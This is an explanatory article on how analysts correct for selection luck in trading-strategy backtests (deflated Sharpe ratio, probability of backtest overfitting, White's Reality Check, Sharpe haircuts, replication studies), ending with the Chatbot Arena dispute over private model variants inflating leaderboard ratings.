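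A blog post, *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018), computes an example in Python. The strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over 1,250 trading days, with a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10. The analyst chose it from 100 independent trials whose annual ratios had a variance of 0.5. The calculation runs as follows:

1. The daily Sharpe ratio is 2.5/√252, or 0.1575, and the daily standard deviation across trials is √(0.5/252), or 0.0445.
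2. For 100 trials, *m*(*N*) is about 2.53, so the threshold is 0.0445 × 2.53, or 0.1127 a day. On an annual scale that is 1.79.
3. The winner's lead over the threshold is 0.1575 − 0.1127, or 0.0448. Multiplying by √1,249 gives 1.58.
4. The term under the root in the denominator is 1 + 3 × 0.1575 + 2.25 × 0.1575², or 1.528. Its square root is 1.236.
5. Dividing 1.58 by 1.236 gives 1.28, and Φ(1.28) is 0.90.

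The strategy therefore misses the usual 95% standard, although its ratio of 2.5 would look almost certain to reflect skill if the analyst had run only one trial. Both corrections lower the result, which would be 0.94 with normally distributed returns and just over 0.95 with 45 trials instead of 100.

The 0.90 is the chance that a strategy whose true ratio equalled the threshold of 1.79 would have scored below 2.5. People often misread this number. The post, for example, concludes that the strategy has a 10% chance of earning nothing, but the threshold is not zero. To get a probability about the strategy's true ratio, an analyst would also have to assume something about how common good strategies are. The 10% isn't the false alarm rate either, because if all 100 strategies were unskilled and their ratios had the stated spread, the best would reach 2.5 only about 2% of the time.

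Applied papers can also get the arithmetic wrong. *Machine Learning Enhanced Multi-Factor Quantitative Trading* (2025) describes a strategy for Chinese shares, chosen from about 50 configurations. The paper reports a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.978, based on an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.63 over roughly 756 days and a threshold of 0.93. Those inputs and the stated skewness and kurtosis yield only about 0.88, which would not pass at 95%.

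The threshold can become too high to reach when there are many trials and little data. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) logged 545 trials before evaluating its planned strategies on 139 days of data. The daily threshold was 0.26, or about 4 when annualized on a 252-day calendar, and none of the strategies came close. Failing under those conditions is only weak evidence that a strategy lacks modest skill.

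### Counting trials that resemble one another

The formula needs a number of independent trials, but an analyst who tests a 20-day average will usually test 21 and 22 days as well. López de Prado's solution is to group similar strategies and count the groups:

1. Calculate the correlation between the returns of every pair of strategies, and convert it to a distance, so that similar strategies lie close together.
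2. Divide the strategies into clusters. *Learning low-frequency temporal patterns for quantitative trading* (2020) describes the method as a modified form of K-means, a standard procedure that assigns each item to the nearest of *K* centres. The modified version also chooses *K*, by checking how well each strategy fits its own cluster compared with the next nearest.
3. Combine the strategies in each cluster into one portfolio, giving less weight to those with more variable returns.
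4. Use the number of clusters as *N*, and the variance of the portfolios' Sharpe ratios as *V*.

*Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) reduced 2,304 trials to nine clusters in this way. Over 179 months, the chosen strategy had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.09 against a threshold of 0.11, for a deflated ratio of 0.40. Counting all 2,304 trials as independent, with the same spread, would have raised the threshold to about 0.25 and lowered the deflated ratio to about 0.02. The strategy fails either way, but in a closer case the grouping could determine whether a strategy passes.

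The number of clusters is only a rough estimate of the effective number of trials. Fifty strategies whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 would probably fall into one cluster, though they amount to two or three independent trials. An analyst who counts the cluster once but reports its best member would set the threshold too low. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) instead uses eigenvalues, which measure how much of the variation lies along each of several uncorrelated directions. If a few directions account for nearly all of it, the effective number of trials is small. Bailey and colleagues suggested a related technique, principal component analysis, for the minimum backtest length.

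Analysts can also correct for similarity twice by mistake. When strategies share most of their errors, their Sharpe ratios lie close together, so *V* is already small. If every pair has the same correlation, the observed *V* and the full count of trials give the right threshold, and reducing the count too would make the threshold too low. The clustering method avoids this by recalculating *V* from the clusters. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* makes neither correction. Most of its logged trials had no Sharpe ratio, so it replaced *V* with the theoretical variance of a single estimate and kept the full count. If its trials were positively correlated, its threshold is too high.

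*V* also includes any real differences in skill among the strategies. A pool of good and bad strategies has a wider spread than luck alone would produce, which raises the threshold for the good ones. A single extreme result can have the same effect. For this reason, *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026), a study of AI agents that search for trading strategies, excluded from the calculation some artificial strategies planted as a demonstration. The agents had to run every other candidate through one evaluation program that recorded it automatically, so the trial count did not depend on anyone's memory.

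### The probability of backtest overfitting

Counting becomes unnecessary if the analyst has kept the returns of every strategy. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, use those records to test the selection procedure itself. They estimate how often the best strategy on one half of the data falls below the median on the other half:

1. Put the returns in a table with a row for each date and a column for each strategy.
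2. Cut the table by date into an even number of equal blocks, such as 16.
3. List every way of choosing half of the blocks. With 16 blocks there are 12,870 (the paper prints 12,780, with two digits swapped).
4. For each choice, find the strategy with the highest Sharpe ratio on the chosen blocks, and rank its ratio among all the strategies on the remaining blocks.
5. Count the share of choices in which that strategy ranks below the median.

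That share is the probability of backtest overfitting. The procedure works with any performance measure that an analyst can calculate on part of the data, and it requires no formula for the distribution of returns. Each half serves once for selection and once for testing, so the selection and testing sets are always the same size. With four years of daily prices, each of 16 blocks covers about three months, which keeps weekly and monthly patterns intact.

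In the random-price example with 8,800 trading rules, the probability of overfitting was 55%. Bailey and colleagues then planted a real pattern in new random prices by raising the returns on the first five trading days of each month. The best rule's Sharpe ratio was 1.54, similar to that of the best rule in the first example, but the probability of overfitting fell to 13%.

For strategies with no skill and no memory, results on one half of the data are unrelated to results on the other, so the probability should average 50%. Bailey and colleagues got values near 100% in their main test of total overfitting, but only because they had adjusted each strategy's returns to give a Sharpe ratio of exactly zero over the whole period. A good result on one half then guaranteed a bad one on the other. They argue that something similar happens in markets when, for example, too many investors crowd into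 the same trade and it later loses money. If so, choosing the best past performer could be worse than choosing at random.

At the other end, they say that a customary approach would reject anything above 5%. That rule would have rejected the planted pattern, which was real but scored 13%. *On the Boundary of Admission Gates* (2026) calls the statistics in this field mature and argues for paying more attention to whether a decision rule for accepting strategies works and what drawbacks it has. One drawback is that a rule can reject good strategies.

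Further simulations mixed one skilled strategy with 99 unskilled ones over 1,000 days. The probability of overfitting was between 0.7 and 0.8 when the skilled strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1, and between 0.1 and 0.2 when it had a ratio of 2. Doubling the number of strategies raised these probabilities slightly, while doubling the number of days lowered the probability for a ratio of 1 to between 0.4 and 0.5.

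#### Criticism of the overlapping splits

In *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties*, Koshiyama and Firoozye (2019) object that the thousands of splits reuse the same few blocks. With 16 blocks, any selection half shares seven of its eight blocks with 64 other selection halves. The results are therefore highly correlated, which undermines standard errors and significance tests. Bailey and colleagues calculated that 16 blocks bring the estimate within one percentage point at 95% confidence, but their formula treats the splits as independent. That margin reflects how finely the procedure counts and doesn't include how much the estimate would change with another four years of prices.

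Bailey and colleagues checked the method against other calculations, using 1,000 simulated tables for each combination of settings. The mean of the 1,000 estimates differed from the right answer by 2.1 percentage points on average and by 9.9 at most, where it was 24.7% instead of 14.8%. The method therefore has little bias in these simulations, but an analyst with one market history gets only one estimate, which can be much further off.

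Koshiyama and Firoozye also dispute the claim that the method preserves the order of events. When the method joins blocks from different years, it puts days side by side that were not consecutive. This probably does little harm if daily returns are almost unrelated, but it could matter for strategies with long runs of gains and losses.

#### Which trials belong in the table

The result depends on which strategies the analyst includes in the table. If the analyst leaves out failed strategies, the winner's rank no longer reflects the full search, and Bailey and colleagues warn that the probability comes out too low. Adding strategies that were bound to fail also distorts the probability, since almost any winner will beat the median of a bad pool. A high probability does not prove that every strategy is worthless, because if all of them are equally good, the winner on one half of the data will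 often fall below the median on the other.

Adaptive search is harder to handle. Bailey and colleagues advise including only the final result of each search. But if the search used the whole price history, each final strategy was tuned on all 16 blocks, so neither half is unseen. The winners may then do well in the test even though they would do badly on new prices. Bailey and colleagues also warn against using the probability of overfitting as a target in the search, because analysts would then overfit to the test itself.

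#### Why not keep some data back?

Most practitioners test a strategy on held-out data. Bailey and colleagues object that the result depends on which period the analyst held out, that the analyst may already know how the market behaved then, and that the method ignores the number of trials. The last objection applies when an analyst returns to the held-out data after each failure. If the analyst uses the data once, for one strategy chosen entirely on other data, the result needs no correction for the earlier trials, though it may still be too noisy to be useful. Bailey and colleagues cite advice against using the method with fewer than 1,000 observations, or about 20 years of data for a strategy that trades weekly.

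### Testing all the candidates together

The economist Halbert White published an earlier solution in 2000, the Reality Check. It tests whether the best of the candidates really beats a benchmark, such as simply holding the market, and it handles correlated strategies without estimating an effective number of trials. Koshiyama and Firoozye set out the steps:

1. For each strategy, calculate the average return above the benchmark, and note the highest average.
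2. Draw dates at random from the history, with repeats, until the artificial history is as long as the real one. Use the same dates for every strategy.
3. Recalculate each strategy's average on those dates, subtract its original average, and record the highest result.
4. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of artificial histories in which the highest result exceeds the one from step 1.

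Subtracting each strategy's original average removes any apparent skill or lack of it, so only luck remains. Using the same dates for every strategy preserves the correlations between them, so near copies barely raise the best result expected from luck. Analysts usually draw runs of consecutive days to preserve short-term patterns as well.

Suppose the best of 200 strategies beat its benchmark by 0.05% a day, and in 180 of 1,000 artificial histories the luckiest strategy did at least as well. The p-value is then 18%, which is weak evidence of skill. According to *On the Boundary of Admission Gates*, Sullivan and colleagues used this kind of test in 1999 to judge popular trading rules against the full set from which they came.

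White's test treats every candidate strategy, even one with a terrible record, as exactly equal to the benchmark. Adding many poor and erratic strategies can therefore make it harder for a good one to pass. In 2005 Peter Hansen introduced the test for superior predictive ability, which reduces the influence of clearly inferior strategies on the comparison. Yin, Miki and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting*, note that this gives the test more power, meaning a better chance of recognizing a truly good strategy.

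A low p-value in White's test is evidence only about the best strategy. Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf extended the method, also in 2005, to find every strategy that beats the benchmark. The analyst accepts all strategies that score above the cut-off from the artificial histories, computes a new and usually lower cut-off from the remaining strategies, and repeats until no more pass. The procedure limits the chance of accepting even one unskilled strategy. A related method, the model confidence set, compares candidates in pairs and returns a group likely to contain the best one. The group is large when the data are uninformative.

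All of these tests require returns for every candidate on the same dates. They can only create artificial histories by rearranging the market history the analyst has, so if that history contains no crash, the artificial histories won't contain one either.

### Haircuts and higher hurdles

Investors who know little about the failed strategies can still discount the winning strategy's record. A common practice is to cut the reported Sharpe ratio in half, according to *Backtesting* (Harvey and Liu, 2015). Harvey and Liu instead calculate a reduction, or "haircut", that depends on the ratio, the length of the record and the number of tests.

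Their method uses the t-statistic, which is the average return divided by its standard error and equals the Sharpe ratio per period times √*T*. From it the analyst gets a p-value, the chance that an unskilled strategy would do at least this well in a single test. If there were *N* independent tests, the chance that at least one would do so is

*p*(multiple) = 1 − (1 − *p*(single))^*N*

The analyst then finds the Sharpe ratio that would have this larger p-value in a single test. In one of Harvey and Liu's examples, a strategy has an annual ratio of 0.75 over 20 years of monthly returns, which gives a p-value of 0.0008. Adjusting for 200 tests raises the p-value to 0.15. In a single test, a ratio of 0.32 would have that p-value, so the haircut is about 60%.

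Real tests are rarely independent, so Harvey and Liu also offer three standard corrections. They illustrate these with six strategies whose p-values are 0.005, 0.009, 0.0128, 0.0135, 0.045 and 0.06. Without a correction, five would pass at the 5% level.

| Correction | Method | Strategies that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Multiplies every p-value by the number of tests | 1 |
| Holm | Multiplies the smallest by six, the next by five, and so on | 2 |
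| Benjamini, Hochberg and Yekutieli | Limits the expected share of false discoveries among the strategies that pass | 4 |

Bonferroni and Holm limit the chance of even one false discovery. Harvey and Liu compare this to the standard for a space mission, where one failed part can be catastrophic. They think an asset manager may accept more mistakes as the number of tests grows, which makes the third method more suitable.

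The haircut is largest for mediocre strategies. According to CXO Advisory, an investment research site, Harvey and Liu found that it is almost always more than 50% for Sharpe ratios below 0.4 and at most 25% for ratios above 1.0. The usual halving therefore cuts too little from weak strategies and too much from strong ones. Bailey, Ger and colleagues conclude that no haircut is safe, because a large enough search can produce any ratio. That is a good argument against a fixed percentage, but Harvey and Liu's haircut grows with the number of tests. It will still be too small if the analyst understates that number.

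A user who doubts the assumed number of tests can try several values. Harvey and Liu provide a program for this, and another that calculates the lowest profit that would be statistically significant. The CFA Institute (2016), a professional body for investment analysts, lists the second program's inputs as the significance level, the number of observations, the strategy's volatility and the assumed number of tests. With 20 years of monthly returns, an annual volatility of 10% and a 5% significance level, a strategy tested alone would need to earn about 0.37% a month above its benchmark. After 200 tests, the Bonferroni correction raises this to about 0.7%.

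For published research, Harvey, Liu and Heqing Zhu proposed a simpler rule. They counted at least 316 factors, meaning characteristics such as company size, that researchers had tested as explanations of stock returns. Yin and colleagues report that Harvey, Liu and Zhu recommended requiring a t-statistic of at least 3.0 for a new factor, instead of the usual 2.0. With 20 years of returns, that raises the required annual Sharpe ratio from 0.45 to 0.67. The 3.0 threshold is still a compromise, since a Bonferroni correction for 316 tests would require about 3.8.

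No formula can determine which tests should count. Koshiyama and Firoozye ask whether analysts who study the same prices should be penalized for one another's attempts, and whether anyone can study financial history without already knowing some of it. An analyst who reads 100 papers and then tests one idea has run one trial but has benefited from many others.

Harvey and Liu also point out that their approach and Bailey and colleagues' probability of backtest overfitting can give different results for the same strategies. If every candidate is truly profitable, even the weakest may pass a significance test, but the probability of backtest overfitting depends only on whether each winner stays above the median. The significance test should matter more to an investor who wants any profitable strategy, and the comparison with the median may matter more to one who must pick a single strategy from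 the group.

### Errors in the backtest itself

All of these tools correct for selection luck, but they take the simulated returns as given, so they cannot detect a flaw in the metric. Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that the probability of backtest overfitting does not reveal wrong trading costs or the use of information that nobody had at the time. *Machine Learning Enhanced Multi-Factor Quantitative Trading* similarly warns that the deflated Sharpe ratio cannot correct a bias that affects every configuration equally.

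Yin and colleagues measured one source of such errors, the software that runs the simulation. They ran 15 strategies through five backtesting programs, using the same US stock prices from 2020 to 2024. With no trading costs, all five gave identical results. With costs, the results for 12 of the strategies differed by less than 0.75 percentage points, but for strategies that trade often the gap in total return reached 3.71 points. The choice of program never turned a positive Sharpe ratio negative. The researchers also examined three programs more closely and found seven defects. By default, Backtrader, a popular program, divided the commission rate the user entered by 100.

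An analyst who compared 1,000 strategies with that setting would tend to pick one that trades too much. The flaw would affect every block of the table and every artificial history, so none of this section's tests would expose it.

### What an analyst must know about discarded trials

The tools that need the least information are the easiest for an outsider to apply, but they depend most on assumptions about the missing trials.

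| Tool | Result | What the analyst must know about discarded trials |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum backtest length | Years of data needed to keep the lucky maximum below a chosen level | The number of independent trials |
| Deflated Sharpe ratio | Strength of the evidence that the winner beats the luck threshold | The effective number of trials and the variance of their Sharpe ratios; clustering also requires their returns |
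| Probability of backtest overfitting | How often the winner on one half falls below the median on the other | The returns of every trial on the same dates |
| Reality Check and test for superior predictive ability | Whether the best strategy beats a benchmark | The returns of every trial on the same dates |
| Romano and Wolf's stepwise test | Which strategies beat the benchmark | The returns of every trial on the same dates |
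| Sharpe ratio haircut | A reduced Sharpe ratio for the winner | The number of tests; Holm's method and that of Benjamini, Hochberg and Yekutieli also require the other p-values or an estimate of their distribution |
| Hurdle of 3.0 for the t-statistic | A pass or fail for a new factor | Nothing about the analyst's own trials; the hurdle reflects a count of factors tested across the field |

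## How selected trading strategies performed afterwards

Researchers have compared the past records of hundreds of selected strategies with their later returns, and usually found that returns fell. One cause is that some strategies were selected because of lucky results, but trading costs, changes in markets and competition from other investors can also lower returns.

### User-written algorithms and bank products

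Quantopian was a website where members of the public wrote and backtested trading algorithms. In *All that Glitters Is Not Gold*, Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016) studied 888 of these algorithms, each with at least six months of results after its backtest. The backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance, a correlation below 0.16.

An annual Sharpe ratio estimated from six months of returns has a sampling error of about 1.4. If the algorithms' true ratios had a standard deviation of one, even knowing them exactly would explain only a third of the variation in six-month results. That is still far more than the 2.5% the backtests explained, so either the backtests predicted quality poorly or the algorithms hardly differed in quality.

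Wiecki and colleagues also found that the gap between backtest and later results was wider when an author had run more backtests. Selection luck, unlike trading costs alone, would produce that pattern. But some authors may have kept testing because their ideas were weak, so the number of backtests may not have caused the whole difference.

*Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez, 2016) examined 215 rule-based strategies that investment banks had developed and sold to clients. The median Sharpe ratio fell by 73% between backtest and live trading. LeCompte, in *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products*, reports medians of 1.20 in the backtest and 0.31 live, for 15 banks and a live period from 2005 to 2015. The average backtest covered 10.7 years and the average live record 4.6, according to MathInvestor's *Backtest overfitting in smart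 beta investments* (2017). Only 18 strategies had a higher Sharpe ratio live than in the backtest, and 65 had a negative one live, meaning they earned less than a safe asset.

The live period included the crash of 2008 and 2009. To reduce its influence, Suhonen and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the three years before and the three years after live trading began. The median fall was still 62%.

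Luck alone could produce a fall in the Sharpe ratio from 1.20 to 0.31. Over 10.7 years, the sampling error of a Sharpe ratio is about 0.31, so the fall is 2.9 times the error. A bank that kept the best of about 300 equally good, independent variants would expect luck to inflate its Sharpe ratio by that much. Without the banks' counts of the variants they tried, these figures can't show whether luck caused all of the fall or only part of it.

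The most complex strategies lost 30 percentage points more of their Sharpe ratio than the simplest. A complex strategy has more settings to adjust, so there are more variants to choose from, which again suggests that selection contributed to the loss. Complex strategies may also have lost more because they cost more to run than was assumed in their backtests.

### Before and after publication

It is hard to know when rivals learned of the idea behind a bank's product, but academic papers have a publication date. McLean and Pontiff (2016) used that date in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* to separate statistical bias from copying. They collected 97 factors that past studies had linked to later stock returns. For each factor, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of stocks with the highest predicted returns and betting against the fifth with the lowest.

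They then compared three periods:

1. The years that the original study covered, 27 on average.
2. The gap between the end of those data and publication, which averaged 56 months.
3. The years after publication, 13 on average, with data ending in 2013.

Selection luck should disappear as soon as the original data end, whereas most investors should start copying a strategy only when they can read the paper. A fall in returns between the end of the data and publication therefore measures bias, and any further fall after publication measures the effect of copying. The average return was 0.58% a month in the original data. It was 26% below that level between the end of the data and publication, and 58% below it after publication. McLean and Pontiff attribute at most 26% of the original return to statistical bias and at least 32% to copying. They call the first figure an upper bound because some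 investors see drafts early and could start copying before publication.

The split could be wrong if markets were changing anyway. McLean and Pontiff also compared each predictor with the others in the same month, which removes any trend that affects them all. The two falls were then 31% and 53%, so the part attributed to publication shrank from 32 percentage points to about 22.

Other evidence also suggests copying, and luck in the original study would not explain any of it. After publication, trading rose in the stocks concerned, and each predictor's returns moved more closely with those of other published predictors and less closely with unpublished ones. Returns also fell less where the stocks were expensive to trade.

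The 26% estimate is uncertain. Returns hardly fell in the first year after the original data ended, although any boost from lucky selection should have disappeared immediately. McLean and Pontiff warn that results for single years are imprecise. In *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, Chen and Zimmermann (2022) put the standard error of the 26% at about ten percentage points, so the data are consistent with anything from no bias to a bias of 46%.

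Even the top of that range is well below the 73% fall for bank products. One likely reason is that the academic studies used more than twice as many years of data, which makes lucky results less likely. McLean and Pontiff also measured the fall in returns, whereas Suhonen and colleagues measured the fall in Sharpe ratios.

### What survives an enormous search

Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, tested whether economic reasoning helps researchers avoid choosing predictors that did well by luck. They built about 29,000 accounting ratios mechanically and selected those with a t-statistic above 2.0 in the years that a published study had used. After those years, the published predictors kept 53% of their original return and the mechanical ones 51%.

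Peer review therefore added little protection, but the search also did less harm than the number of ratios tried would suggest. If all the ratios had been worthless, the selected ones would, on average, have kept none of their advantage afterwards. Over decades of data, the real differences between the ratios were evidently large compared with the differences due to luck.

Chen and colleagues identified the kinds of ratio that had worked best from 1963 to 1980, such as measures of investment and share issuance. On average, strategies based on these ratios lost none of their return from 1981 to 2004, but afterwards they earned only 40% as much as they had from 1963 to 1980. If luck in the original choice had caused this fall, it would have appeared soon after 1980, not 24 years later. Cheaper trading, the internet and investors' growing knowledge of the research are more likely causes.

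### Whether most published findings replicate

Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2014) argued in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns* that most claimed findings in financial economics are probably false. Hou, Xue and Zhang (2020) re-tested 452 published predictors and found that only 35% passed the usual significance test, which seemed to confirm this. In *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023) reported a replication rate of 82.4% for 153 predictors and showed how each change of method affected the result.

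| Change, each added to those above | Share of predictors that pass |
|---|---|
| Hou, Xue and Zhang's result | 35% |
| Longer sample, 15 more predictors, different portfolio rules | 55.6% |
| Leave out predictors that the original papers had not found significant | 61.3% |
| Count only the return that exposure to the market does not explain | 82.4% |
| Apply a standard correction for multiple tests | 75.6% |
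| Replace that correction with a Bayesian model | 82.4% |

None of the first three changes, which produce the entire increase, corrects for luck. Adjusting for market exposure has the largest effect of any single choice. For example, a strategy that buys stable stocks and bets against volatile ones may earn nothing overall, but still do better than its negative market exposure would predict. Such a strategy fails under Hou and colleagues' method but succeeds under Jensen and colleagues' method.

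The Bayesian model starts from the assumption that no predictor earns extra returns, then counts related findings as evidence for one another. A standard correction instead requires stronger evidence for each predictor as more are tested. The model gave the same 82.4% when Jensen and colleagues added data from 93 countries, most of which the original studies had not used.

A predictor passes this test if its average return is reliably above zero. The main US test includes the years in which the original researchers found the effect, so a predictor could lose half its return afterwards and still pass. The 82.4% pass rate is therefore compatible with McLean and Pontiff's 58% fall in returns. Jensen and colleagues expect some fall because their model treats part of every good result as luck. The actual fall was somewhat larger than the model predicts, and they say copying or data mining could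 explain the difference. Two of the three work at AQR, an investment firm that may use similar methods.

Chen and Zimmermann also think the bias is modest, at 10% to 15% of the original returns. They treat each t-statistic as a true part plus luck with a variance of one. To match the published results, the true part needs a standard deviation of about three, or a variance of about nine, so luck accounts for about a tenth of the total variance. Of 207 published predictors, 121 have a t-statistic above 3, well over the usual cutoff of 2.0, and 26 have one above 6, which luck would almost never produce. The estimate relies on published results to infer what the unpublished ones looked like. Chen and Zimmermann also limit their conclusion to comparisons between stocks, and find signs of much larger bias in studies that try to forecast the whole market.

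#### The right threshold

Chen and Zimmermann used Harvey, Liu and Zhu's statistical model to calculate that only 8.8% of findings with a t-statistic above 1.96 would be false. Raising the threshold to 2.3 would reduce this to 5%, and raising it to the recommended 3.0 would reduce it to 1%, a stricter standard than most fields use. On this reading, Harvey, Liu and Zhu showed that many findings fail a strict test, but did not show that most are false.

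In *What Threshold Should be Applied to Tests of Factor Models?*, Harvey, Sancetta and Zhao (2026) nevertheless defend a t-statistic cutoff of at least 3.0, using a method that needs no assumption about how many tests researchers ran. They also recommend the local false discovery rate, which is the probability that a finding with a given t-statistic is false. This probability can be high near the threshold even when the average over all findings is low. In Chen and Zimmermann's calculation, 19% of the findings with t-statistics between 1.96 and 3.0 are false, more than twice the overall rate. An investor considering a predictor with a t-statistic of 2.2 has good reason to care about the higher figure.

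#### Real effects that large investors cannot use

A fund can earn nothing from a genuine predictor. In *What Useful Alphas?*, Chen and Welch (2026) calculated the median monthly return of about 200 published predictors before trading costs, with and without the smallest companies.

| Period | All stocks | Without the smallest companies |
|---|---|---|
| Through 2005 | 0.48% | 0.26% |
| After 2005 | 0.19% | 0.07% |

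Both figures in the top row cover the same years, so later luck does not explain the difference between them. The published return is a flawed metric for large funds because it includes profits from tiny companies, whose stocks they cannot easily trade. Another decade of data on all stocks would still include those profits.

The fall down each column reflects both selection luck and real change. Chen and Welch believe that most of these effects were real and shrank because investors traded on them. They cite an estimate that, across all stocks after 2005, the average predictor lost about 0.01% a month after trading costs.

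A fund that used only the predictors that still seemed to work would be making a new selection, based mostly on luck. Among large stocks after 2005, the t-statistics had a variance of 1.09, when luck alone would give about 1, so only about 8% of the spread reflected real differences between predictors. The best predictor had earned 0.66% a month, which fell to 0.06% after correcting for luck. By the same kind of calculation, luck had accounted for only a tenth of the spread in the original studies, before the real differences shrank.

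### Whether the corrections predict later returns

Few researchers have checked whether finance's statistical tests identify strategies that go on to do well. The most direct check is of MinervaScore, a grade that combines the deflated Sharpe ratio, the probability of backtest overfitting, the test for superior predictive ability and a minimum record length. Its developers calibrated it on 359,062 backtests and then ran a prespecified test on real markets. *On the Boundary of Admission Gates* reports a correlation of 0.013 between grade and later performance, which is indistinguishable from zero. This result does not support using the grade to forecast performance, though one of its components might do better alone.

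*On the Boundary of Admission Gates* also reports simulations with 40 candidate strategies per run, a few of them known to be profitable. The gate accepted only candidates that passed four checks, including a deflated Sharpe ratio of at least 0.95. In one setting with weak signals, picking the strategy with the best backtest meant picking a worthless one 19% of the time. The gate made one such mistake in 29 acceptances, but it accepted nothing in 93% of runs. With strong signals, picking the best backtest was almost always right anyway. The gate also rejected every profitable strategy when the researcher gave it total returns instead of returns above the market, because market swings obscured the signal.

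Investors who used Harvey and Liu's haircut to forecast the bank products' live results would have expected too much. If an analyst assumes 200 tests, the formula cuts a Sharpe ratio of 1.20 over 10.7 years by about 39%, but the actual median fall was 73%. The haircut adjusts for statistical significance and was not designed to forecast live results.

Shrinking estimates toward zero has somewhat better support. Jensen and colleagues found that predictors with higher original returns generally had higher later returns too, as their model implies, though the strongest faded more than it predicted. *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, a study of published predictors, found that the year of publication explained 30% of the variation in how far their Sharpe ratios fell, with the expected fall growing by five percentage points for each later year of publication. The number of operations needed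 to calculate a predictor also helped predict the fall, which is consistent with the larger losses of complex bank products. However, publication year can't be used to tell whether copying or overfitting caused the larger falls, since both may have increased over time.

In *How hard is it to pick the right model?*, Aparicio and López de Prado (2018) used simulations to test the model confidence set, a method that tries to identify a group containing the best strategy. They found that it was not robust to multiple testing and needed a very strong signal to be useful. The Sharpe ratios it required are rare in practice. The paper reports that even the best hedge funds typically average below 2, and that the S&P 500 index of large US companies had a ratio of 0.38 between 1996 and 2014.

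## The Chatbot Arena dispute over private model variants

An investor can check a backtest by trading the strategy with real money. The nearest equivalent in AI is a leaderboard that keeps testing a model on new questions after its release. One such leaderboard is Chatbot Arena, a website that university researchers launched in 2023 and that is now called Arena. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings, which people now use to judge billions of dollars of investment, according to Willison (2025) in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*.

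In April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al.) reported that Arena let some AI companies test many private variants and publish only the best score. The paper estimated that testing ten variants could add about 100 points to a rating. Arena replied that even 50 variants would add only about 11 points.

### From votes to ratings

Counting wins would favor models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of their matches. It gives each model a strength, β, and assumes that model *i* beats model *j* with probability

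*P*(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^(β*ⱼ* − β*ᵢ*))

A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. Two models never have to meet, because their results against common opponents link them. Arena then converts each strength to a rating:

rating = 1000 + 173.7 × β

The 173.7 is 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10, so a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of its matches, and a model with a 10-point lead should win 51.4%.

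A vote between two equally strong models is like a coin toss. After *n* such votes, the standard error of β is 2/√*n*, so the standard error of the rating is about 347/√*n*. That is 6.3 points after 3,000 votes and 27 points after 163. Arena shows a confidence interval beside each rating and uses it to rank models, so a model with a slightly higher rating does not always get a higher rank.

### What the audit found

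Most of Singh's co-authors worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard. They became suspicious in late 2024, when they asked Arena why one of their models appeared in so few matches and learned that some companies were testing several private variants at once.

Unreleased models compete on Arena under codenames such as "goose" and "kronus". To find out who made them, the researchers collected 5,864 matches between January and March 2025 and asked the models to identify themselves. On the main leaderboard, they attributed 27 private variants to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. They found none from academic labs. They attributed another 16 to Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that read images. Meta released its Llama 4 models in April.

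A model's answer about who made it is not always reliable. Some of Arena's own experimental systems, which forward questions to other companies' models, gave answers identifying themselves as ChatGPT. The researchers published the codenames and sample answers so that companies could correct mistakes.

The conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* says that one company tested 27 private variants before making one model public in second place. The researchers could count Meta's private variants, but they could not check how Meta chose among them because they could not see the scores. Messing says that Meta published only the top scorer, which is a plausible inference but not something the researchers observed.

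Arena's rules allowed a company to choose that way. LMArena, as Arena was then called, explained that the leaderboard publishes scores only for models that companies eventually release. A company could therefore test many variants, see their scores and release the one voters liked best, while the other scores stayed private.

#### The simulation

To estimate the advantage, Singh and colleagues drew ratings at random from a normal distribution with a mean of 1200 and kept the highest. They repeated this 100 times for each number of variants from one to 50. The main text of a revised version of the paper says ten variants add about 100 points, but its appendix describes the same chart as showing a 50-point gain from 20 variants.

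These figures assume different spreads in the variants' ratings. For the best of ten variants to lead by 100 points, the standard deviation must be about 65 points. For the best of 20 to lead by 50, it must be only 27. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the researchers chose the standard deviation arbitrarily and that this choice determined their result. The objection is correct. The simulation shows that the best score rises with the number of variants, but not how much it rose on Arena.

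#### The live test

In March 2025 the researchers also submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, without telling Arena that they were the same. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models in between. The researchers used only two copies to avoid wasting voters' time.

They then compared two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B. Cohere's internal tests had rated both as strong candidates for release, and each did slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. On Arena they scored 1097 and 1059, and nine other models ranked between them.

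### How Arena replied

Arena pointed out that the researchers left out the error bars. It gave the identical copies' scores as 1069, plus or minus 27, and 1054 (not 1052), plus or minus about 20. If these are 95% confidence intervals, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 17 points. Two identical models would then differ by at least 17 points about a third of the time, so the result was unremarkable.

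But the researchers had said the copies were identical. They argued that a company could enter the same model twice and publish the higher score. Overlapping error bars support this argument, because they mean the company would just be picking the luckier score. The 38-point gap between the two versions of the larger model is harder to attribute to luck alone. If the error bars were of similar size, the gap would be a little over two standard errors, so voters probably did prefer one version.

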